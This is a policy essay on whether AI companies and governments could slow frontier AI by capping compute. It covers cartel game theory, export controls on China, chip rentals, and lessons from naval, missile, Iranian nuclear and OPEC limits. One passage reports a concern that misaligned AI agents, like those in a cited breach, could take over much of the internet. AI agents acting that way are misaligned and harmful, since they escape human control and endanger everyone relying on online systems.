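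Quick detection can remove the temptation. Suppose that once B discovers the cheating, the agreement collapses and each company gets 3 from then on. If a share *w* of the future's value comes after the discovery, cheating is worth

7(1 − w) + 3w = 7 − 4w

If *w* is above 25%, this is less than the 6 that A gets by complying. If B would find out within a month, nearly all the value comes after that, so A does better by complying. If B would need a year, and A thinks a year's lead could decide the race, A may do better by cheating.

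When risk is included, as in the last column, A does best by keeping to the limit if B does, because exceeding it would give A 5 instead of 6. But if B exceeds the limit, A prefers to exceed it too, because −1 is better than −2. Each company would therefore comply without the threat of a penalty if it were confident that the other was complying. Anthropic's June offer fits this version of the game, since the company said it would pause if others verifiably did.

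The companies could reassure each other about some limits more easily than others. Rivals can see a large new data center in time to respond, but not what its chips are doing. An agreement to limit research compute therefore needs someone inside each company to check how the chips are used.

Embedded evaluators could play this role. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

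Rivals who exchange detailed business data can face antitrust liability even if they don't agree on a limit. Having an auditor publish broad percentages, or report only whether each company complied, would be legally safer than having the companies send each other their records.

### Safety or protection from competition?

The payoff table also shows why outsiders suspect the companies' motives. Even in the column that ignores risk, the agreement raises each company's profits from 3 to 6, so a company that only wanted less competition could propose the same agreement as one that feared disaster.

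There is good evidence that the fear is real. Employees of competing companies signed the July statement, and Amodei has written about AI risks for years. He now worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face breach, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research would greatly reduce the danger.

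Critics argue that the companies stand to gain from a slowdown. Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the companies may be sincere but argues that a slowdown would also help them strategically, because models have improved faster than the companies could exploit them. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

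Anthropic's buildout raises similar doubts. On June 10, as Amodei renewed his call for government power to block dangerous models, investors announced the $35 billion plan to finance chips for the company, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). Anthropic could want everyone to slow down and still buy more chips because it expects its rivals to keep building, but it could also be trying to enter any future freeze with as much compute as possible.

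A related charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep out competitors. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* applies it to the power to block models that Amodei has proposed, which could stop rivals from releasing open models that anyone can download. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes Amodei's reply that regulation can entrench companies or restrain them, depending on what it contains, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. His testing proposal would spare small developers but still cover a well-funded newcomer that trained a large model.

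Good intentions don't excuse an illegal agreement. The terms of a proposal are a better guide than motives to whether it protects the public or the companies. A limit would serve a cartel poorly if it bound the largest developers most tightly, exempted companies far behind them, and let outsiders impose penalties. Freezing each company's current share of compute, however, would help a cartel by preventing smaller rivals from catching up.

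## Would restrained development move abroad?

American companies that slow down, whether by agreement or by law, still have competitors abroad. Economists use the word leakage for activity that escapes a rule by moving beyond its reach. Limits on American compute could leak in three ways:

- American companies build their data centers in other countries.
- Foreign developers, chiefly Chinese ones, keep going and catch up.
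- Restricted chips reach foreign developers anyway, through smugglers or through cloud companies that rent them out.

The US government could largely prevent companies from moving frontier AI development abroad, because nearly every alternative site would need chips that the government can withhold. Preventing China from catching up would be harder. If the United States alone stopped developing frontier AI, its lead over China would probably last between 7 and 15 months.

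### Building elsewhere

Singapore, which is short of land and power, stopped approving new data centers in 2019. It lifted the pause in January 2022 but kept tight quotas, and in 2023 it awarded only about 80 MW to four projects. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, had about 10 MW of data centers in 2021. By 2024 it had roughly 1,300 MW, according to the market researcher DC Byte, though that figure includes sites still under construction or only planned. Singapore's capacity grew from about 1,000 MW to 1,400 MW, partly because projects approved before the pause kept opening.

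The pause probably explains only part of Johor's boom. Johor also had cheap land and power, Malaysia offered tax breaks, and demand for cloud services was growing across Southeast Asia. Most of the growth came after the pause ended. Some of the later demand came from Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best Nvidia chips at home.

Around 2022, Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, effectively stopped accepting new data centers in the Dublin area, and it didn't expect to resume before 2028. But electricity use by Ireland's data centers rose from about 4 TWh in 2021 to about 7 TWh in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. That is an increase in average draw from roughly 460 MW to 790 MW. Existing sites could keep growing because they had contracts for much more power than they were using. Some projects presumably went to other countries, but demand was rising all over Europe,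 so it's hard to say how many.

Both cases mostly involve ordinary cloud data centers, which benefit from being near their users. A training cluster can be almost anywhere, so frontier development should be easier to move.

The best evidence on where development would move is a financial model in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment think tank. The model compares the lifetime value of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries. The United States ranks near the top, alongside the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A one-year delay would cost an American site $543 million, about 5.5% of its value and more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The United States would then fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A moratorium with no end date would be worse for investors than a one-year delay, so companies would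 have a strong reason to build abroad.

Companies couldn't move abroad quickly. Getting from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the UAE and two to three years in most of the other countries. If an American freeze began today, a company that responded by starting again abroad would have a working site in late 2028 at the earliest. The freeze would therefore delay development even if every project eventually moved.

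Whether development would move abroad depends partly on what the rule covers. A company could avoid a ban on building data centers in the United States by building in Abu Dhabi. A limit on how much compute an American developer uses for research could cover its chips wherever they are. To escape that limit, the company itself would have to move, along with its staff and owners.

### What have chip controls done to Chinese AI?

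The nearest thing to a test of restrained compute is China, where the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips since October 2022. The controls have left a large gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centers, at 7% of that of Colossus 2. Their estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents has a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000, because they had to infer the chips from the site's power and Huawei's sales. (With Colossus 2 at 1.475 million, the share would be about 5.5%.)

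*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) finds that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei. The gap between the United States and China is smaller because China also uses foreign chips. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts American compute at about seven times China's.

Yet Chinese models are only months behind. Wang estimates the gap at six to nine months, and the AI Futures Project at four to eight. DeepSeek researchers put it at three to six months in internal discussions in October, according to a newsletter article that draws on reporting by *The Information* (Parekh 2026, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*). These estimates are informal, and the gap depends on which tasks one compares.

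The growth model from Whitfill and colleagues helps show how surprising this is. If compute at the frontier quadruples every year, a developer with a seventh as much is about 17 months behind:

ln 7 ÷ ln 4 = 1.4 years

Chinese models should then be 17 months behind too, if Chinese developers have to discover all their own algorithms. If they can copy every American algorithm immediately, they lack only the training compute, and the model gives a lag of about nine months. Most reported lags are shorter than that, so either something besides copied algorithms is helping or the national totals exaggerate the gap between individual developers. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that both countries divide their chips among many uses.

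Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, probably helps a lot. It lets a developer acquire some of a better model's abilities without repeating the work behind them. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing it much more aggressively in September 2026. Parekh reports that the DeepSeek researchers expected the gap to reach nine months if distillation became impossible. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper figure.

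Open publication also helps Chinese and American developers learn from each other. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step, about four months after OpenAI unveiled o1, the first major model of this kind. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a detailed account of its training, which American developers could then use.

Another confounder is that Chinese companies spend less on AI than American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. *Why America Wins* estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips that year, and that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for them. These two estimates imply that American companies bought about 6.4 times as much compute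 (4 × 1.6), close to Wang's figure of seven. With the same spending but no controls, the gap would still have been fourfold. But some Chinese companies may have spent less because they couldn't get the chips they wanted, in which case the controls explain more of the gap than this calculation implies.

### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people concluded that chip export controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to do more with less computing power. DeepSeek was charging about 4% of OpenAI's price for a comparable model, and V3, the model R1 was built on, used several new techniques that made it cheaper to train and run. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes growing adoption of compute-efficient open models and the first training runs on Chinese chips.

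Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* argues that more efficient training techniques don't make large amounts of compute unnecessary. Developers with more chips can use the same techniques to build bigger models. DeepSeek described its limited access to chips as a significant obstacle. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) concludes that export controls on chips substantially slowed China, but that they affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. A determined company can gather enough chips for one good model, but it is much harder to also find enough for thousands of experiments and millions of customers.

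Compute scarcity seems to have pushed Chinese developers toward efficiency and also held them back. Nobody can measure the second effect well, because the export controls were never tight. The controls did not stop China from producing strong models, and a limit on American compute probably wouldn't stop American companies from producing them either.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Estimates of chip smuggling are very rough. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000. American officials have since cracked down on smuggling, and Parekh reports that renting chips abroad became more popular than smuggling them.

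Renting foreign compute was legal, and Chinese developers have rented a lot of it. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts Chinese use of foreign clouds at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. China's developers may therefore have had more compute from foreign clouds than from Huawei's main AI chip.

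The Chinese company Moonshot AI relied on rented chips to train Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models of 2026. After its release, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. On November 19, the bureau brought in a rule meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main parts:

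- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. This applies worldwide.
- Data centers that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.
- Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand need a license whoever will use them, unless the buyer is an American company.

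"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about a month, but a 10^27 run would take more than 80 years. Sites that share work over a network count as one, but a Chinese developer could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. This would be a poor way to train a large model but good enough for experiments or serving customers.

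The rule has already led Moonshot to drop a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. Before the rule came out, Chinese companies had hurried to reserve capacity abroad, according to a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources and summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Huawei similarly had time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory in 2024 because the press reported planned controls on it six months early. Any limit on compute that governments announce well in advance will probably produce the same rush.

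Enforcement will be difficult because a company that rents out compute may not know who its real customer is. Parekh lists leasing through intermediaries as one option Chinese developers still have. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses the compute it gets unless cloud companies are required to identify their customers.

American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026, the same bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing applications case by case. In November, Nvidia halted all its sales to China, while Beijing was blocking imports to help its own chipmakers. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group expects the United States to end up somewhere between bargaining away its export controls and enforcing them strictly.

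### How long would the American lead last?

The usual argument against the United States acting alone is that it would give up its lead, and China would then develop the same dangerous systems with less concern for safety or freedom. The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and fewer new algorithms to copy or steal. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

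A simple formula shows what that estimate depends on. If both countries' speeds are fractions of the frontier's old pace, then

months until China catches up = American lead in months ÷ (China's speed − America's speed)

How fast China would progress after an American halt is hard to estimate. Suppose Chinese developers had been copying every American algorithm and now had to find new ones with a seventh of the experimental compute. In the model from Whitfill and colleagues, Chinese algorithms would at first improve at only 16–40% of the old pace. China's training compute would keep growing, so its overall progress would fall to about 60–70% of the old pace. The table assumes 60% for a halt and 80% if the United States continued at half speed, which would leave China some new algorithms to copy.

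| American lead at the start | US halts, China keeps its old pace | US halts, China slows to 60% | US slows to 50%, China to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 15 months | 30 months |

The third column seems the most realistic for a halt, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year falls within it. Chinese developers could do better than this for a while by distilling the American models already on sale. The calculation also assumes that their compute keeps growing as fast as before, so they could do worse if the new rule on rented chips works.

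The United States would lose its lead more slowly under a freeze on data center construction than under a halt to development, because American companies would keep improving models on the chips they had. If American compute stood still and China's tripled every year, China would match the American total in about 21 months. But a halt to development is easier to reverse. American companies would still have their chips and could resume work within days if China got close, whereas after a construction freeze they would have to wait for new data centers to be built.

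Mild safety rules would barely affect the AI race with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules then under discussion would use up 1–2% of a tenfold American advantage in compute. With compute quadrupling every year, 2% is about five days of growth. This estimate is a good answer to people who oppose testing requirements because of China, but it doesn't apply to a pause. The same essay notes that most people who want a pause want China to join it.

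The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to stop a foreign government from stealing their models. If China can steal each new model soon after it is finished, an American company that races ahead advances AI in both countries. Slowing down while improving security could then give the United States a larger lead later, when the models matter more. This is plausible, but companies would have to use the time to improve security, and a limit on compute wouldn't make them do that.

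The lead could also be more valuable later. When the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a six-month lead means American models can manage tasks about three times as long. If AI research speeds up further, the same six months will be a much larger gap in capability. A country that uses up its lead in 2027 won't have it in 2029, when a pause might be more useful. The AI Futures Project accepts this but still favors some early pacing, partly because a government that waits for the ideal time may miss it. Anthropic's essay on AI leadership in 2028 instead calls for tighter chip controls and action against distillation so that democracies keep their lead. Both measures would benefit the company commercially, but they would also give the United States more time if it decided to slow down.

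A unilateral halt seems likely to gain about a year, which could be used for a specific purpose such as fixing security or negotiating with Beijing. A longer delay, such as the five years that safety research might need, would require restraining China as well.

### What could chip-producing countries enforce?

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control most of the supply chain for advanced AI chips. If they agreed to limit how many chips went to each country, they could stop the buildout from moving to the UAE, Finland, Canada or India, which all depend on imported chips. *The Compute Coalition* proposes an alliance of democracies for a different purpose, to keep most of the buildout on their own territory, but the alliance would include many of the countries whose cooperation a slowdown would need.

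The coalition would have less control over China, which makes its own chips, though a shortage of memory severely limits how many it can produce. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. That comparison assumes Nvidia keeps growing. If the coalition froze its own production as part of a slowdown, Huawei's share would rise every year, and the coalition would eventually have to choose between ending the freeze and falling behind.

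The coalition's members would also have to act together, which they haven't always done. As of early 2025, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted spare parts and upgrades for advanced chipmaking tools in China, but had refused to stop their companies from servicing machines already installed there. The companies argued that Chinese engineers trained on the equipment would take over the work. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, uses such machines to make Huawei's AI chips.

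A single large exception to export controls could undo years of restriction. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Export controls also can't recover chips that China already has or reveal how they are being used. A coalition could keep China's compute well below America's for several years, but only the Chinese government could make Chinese developers stop.

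## What do past limits on ships, missiles, centrifuges and oil teach?

A long slowdown that included China would need an agreement between rivals. Past agreements between rivals to limit valuable things mostly held for what the parties could count from outside, but competition moved to what the agreements left out. A compute cap would leave out algorithms unless governments also restricted research.

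### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building expensive new battleships. In February 1922, they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), capped the total tonnage of "capital ships", mainly battleships, that each country could have once it had replaced its old ones. The United States and Britain got 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, no country could start building a capital ship for ten years. The countries had to make surplus ships unfit for war within six months and scrap them within eighteen.

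Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the Americans would have to shrink theirs, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

The treaty limited the American navy as follows.

| Type of ship | Total tonnage | Largest ship | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 27,000 tons (33,000 for two of them) | 8 inches |
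| All other warships | No limit | 10,000 tons | 8 inches |

Because the treaty set no total for smaller warships, all five navies built cruisers close to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. A second treaty in 1930, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause on capital ships through 1936 and capped cruisers for the three largest navies. Japan responded with the Mogami class, which carried 6-inch guns to comply but could take 8-inch guns later. Japan fitted them in 1939.

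The Washington treaty did not provide for inspections. Governments told each other when they started and finished a ship, and reported its size and weight. That was enough to prevent a secret battleship fleet, because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that many people can see. It was less effective for weight. Japan declared the Mogami cruisers at 8,500 tons, but they were considerably heavier.

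The Washington Naval Treaty kept battleship construction very low for about 14 years. But any member could end it for everyone with two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. The United States, Britain and France then agreed without Japan on a successor, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. In 1937, Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

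Each of the treaty's main limits has an equivalent for compute. The limit on total tonnage corresponds to a cap on a country's chips, the 35,000-ton limit to a cap on one cluster or training run, and the building pause to a freeze on new data centers. A compute treaty that capped large clusters but allowed any number of small ones would repeat the naval treaty's mistake with cruisers. The notice period would work less well for AI. Two years' notice gave other navies time to start building ships, but a country that still had its chips could start a large training run the day it withdrew.

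### Missiles

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their nuclear missile forces through the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The *Interim Agreement* (1972) prohibited new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and capped launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Each side checked the other with its own satellites and other intelligence, and both promised not to hide anything from this monitoring.

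Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on the missiles inside. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the agreement set no limit on warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union were free to modernize their missiles, and new technology let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target.

The Americans deliberately left these missiles unlimited. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) shows that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger expected the technology to restore American superiority. American briefing notes, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), predicted that the technology would increase the main land-based force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100. Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms control agency, had warned in 1969 that if you leave some weapons unlimited,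 "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

The Soviet Union deployed its own version in 1974. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) published yearly figures from a Soviet official's papers. The table adds them up, leaving out the oldest missiles and counting only warheads that could hit separate targets.

| Year | Soviet land-based launchers | Warheads | Warheads per launcher |
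|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 1,293 | 1,293 | 1.0 |
| 1977 | 1,416 | About 3,160 | 2.2 |
| 1984 | 1,398 | About 6,030 | 4.3 |

The American force changed in a similar way. According to the Naval Submarine League, the number of US missiles and bombers stayed between 1,875 and 2,200 until 1990, while their warheads peaked at around 13,600 in 1987.

The Pentagon's official history, *SALT II*, concludes that the SALT agreements made the arms race worse because they allowed multiple warheads and modernization. That may be too harsh. The United States had been deploying multiple-warhead missiles since 1970, and without SALT I both countries might have added warheads and launchers. But SALT I clearly didn't stop either side's destructive power from growing.

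A cap on the number of chips would have the same weakness, because owners could replace old chips with faster ones. A cap in FLOP/s would prevent that but still let developers get more capability from each operation. Soviet warheads per launcher grew 2.2-fold over the five years SALT I was meant to last. If better algorithms cut compute needs threefold a year, a 2.2-fold gain in efficiency would take about nine months.

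Hidden quality also caused false alarms. US intelligence estimated that a new generation of Soviet missiles would typically land within 220–280 meters of their targets, but Soviet planners put the figure at 350–400 meters. Some American projections predicted that the Soviet Union would have 14,000 land-based warheads by the mid-1980s, more than twice Podvig's figure. These fears helped justify a large American buildup. Even after the Cold War, Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, couldn't establish how many warheads each Soviet missile carried, so they used the maximum or the number in treaty counting rules. Governments that can count each other's chips but can't see each other's algorithms could make similar mistakes, and might leave a treaty because of an advance that never happened.

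### Centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers is the closest precedent for a compute cap, because it limited machines that also have civilian uses. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Power plants need uranium that is a few percent uranium-235, while weapons usually need about 90%.

The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at its Natanz plant for ten years. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched gas. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had regular access to Natanz, used cameras and seals there, and monitored uranium mines and centrifuge workshops.

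The main purpose of these limits was to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb if it abandoned the deal. Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units, so a rough calculation is:

breakout time = work needed ÷ work the centrifuges do each year

- Work needed for one bomb, starting from natural uranium: about 5,000 units
- Work per year: 5,060 centrifuges × about 0.9 units = about 4,550 units
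- Breakout time: 5,000 ÷ 4,550 = 1.1 years

A stock of partly enriched uranium would shorten the breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, because much of the enrichment is already done. The 300 kg that the Iran deal permitted contained only about 7 kg of uranium-235, and inspectors assume that one bomb takes about 25 kg. The Obama administration estimated that the whole deal extended the breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

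Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and from July 2019 Iran openly exceeded one limit after another. It installed better centrifuges and enriched uranium to 60%, and its breakout time fell to weeks or less. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. Good inspections had prevented secret cheating, but they couldn't stop a government from leaving the deal.

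### Oil

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has set production quotas for its members since 1982. Limiting output keeps the price up, but members face the same prisoner's dilemma as AI companies that agree to limit compute. They have often exceeded their quotas, and OPEC has no strong way to punish them. In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia made up for the others by cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day to less than 4 million. It gave up and raised production in late 1985, and the price fell by more than half in 1986.

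OPEC members also found ways around the quotas, which cover crude oil but not condensate, a very light oil that often comes from gas fields. In the 1980s, when members were arguing that larger reserves should earn a larger quota, several suddenly reported much larger reserves. AI companies that expected a freeze would have a similar reason to stock up on chips before it began.

Small violations of a compute agreement among companies would do little harm. If a developer's compute normally quadruples every year, exceeding a cap by 10% puts it about 25 days ahead. Large secret violations are more dangerous with compute than with oil. Extra oil has to go to a buyer, so outsiders can trace it through tankers and customers, and OPEC uses outside estimates as well as members' own figures. A company that secretly uses its chips for research doesn't have to sell anything. Other oil producers can also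 respond to cheating by raising their own output, but if a developer gained a decisive lead, its rivals might not get a chance to respond.

### A breakout time for chips

The centrifuge calculation also works for compute, with FLOP in place of separative work. Suppose governments want at least a year's warning before anyone can finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP. At 50% utilization, an H100 performs 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. The largest stock of chips a country could keep is then

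10^27 ÷ (5 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) = about 63,000 H100-equivalents

That is about 0.3% of all those sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Iran had to remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges to bring its breakout time to a year, while a large AI power would have to give up nearly all its chips.

The result depends heavily on which training run governments fear, so the table also shows a run 100 times as large. The last column again assumes threefold yearly gains from algorithms.

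| H100-equivalents in the country | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Time to 10^29 FLOP | Time to match that larger run after two years of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63,000 | 1 year | 100 years | 11 years |
| 1 million | 23 days | 6.3 years | 8 months |
| 10 million | 2.3 days | 231 days | 26 days |

In practice, a country would need extra time to connect its chips, prepare data and fix problems. It would save time by starting from an existing model, which resembles a stock of partly enriched uranium. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in 2015. A country could hand over a model too, but nobody could be sure it hadn't kept a copy.

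A breakout time of a year may be longer than necessary, because it only has to exceed the time other governments need to notice a violation and stop it. If they could do both within 30 days, the limit for a 10^27 run would be about 770,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half the size of Colossus 2. A treaty that left a country with 10 million chips would need inspectors who could cut the power within two days.

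### What treaty drafters take from these cases

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for almost every article of their draft treaty. They use the Washington treaty to show that governments will accept limits below what they already have, and START, the 1991 US-Soviet arms reduction treaty, to show that governments will accept inspections. But they caution that precedents show only that such measures are feasible, not that they would work for AI.

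Scher and colleagues also borrow the idea of breakout time. The treaty's Executive Council could limit annual chip production to what is needed to replace old chips and allow modest growth, so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave. They accept that dismantling the chip industry would lengthen breakout time much further, but they prefer to keep the chips for their civilian benefits and rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules. That is reasonable if enforcement takes days, but governments took much longer to respond to most of the violations described above.

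Harack and colleagues are more cautious about the comparison. They conclude that AI agreements similar to older ones, such as those on civilian nuclear technology, are about as easy to verify as those agreements. But rules about what data centers compute are a new problem, because other countries can't reliably tell from outside what a data center is computing.

Chips also have far more civilian value than the things governments limited in the past. Battleships had no commercial use, so scrapping them saved governments money. Companies are building data centers mostly because they expect to sell what the chips produce. Iran got relief from sanctions in return for limiting its centrifuges, and OPEC's members got a higher oil price. A compute cap would mainly give a country a lower risk of disaster, and governments disagree about how large that risk is.

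Another difference is that governments owned the battleships and missiles they gave up, whereas private companies own most AI chips. Scher and colleagues reply that treaties have bound private industry before. Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the US government keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The government could also seize chips if it paid for them, but buying 10 million H100-equivalents at $30,000 each would cost $300 billion. The treaty they propose would avoid most of that cost by leaving the chips with their owners.

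Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could make an agreement easier to start by monitoring the largest clusters first and smaller ones later. They compare this to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where tests were hard to detect. The treaty also shows the danger of starting with what is easy to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

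START limited each side to 6,000 of the warheads that SALT I had left out and let inspectors check on site, but it came 19 years later. Even if governments learn to verify data center computation in the five years that Harack and colleagues expect, algorithms will have had that long to improve.
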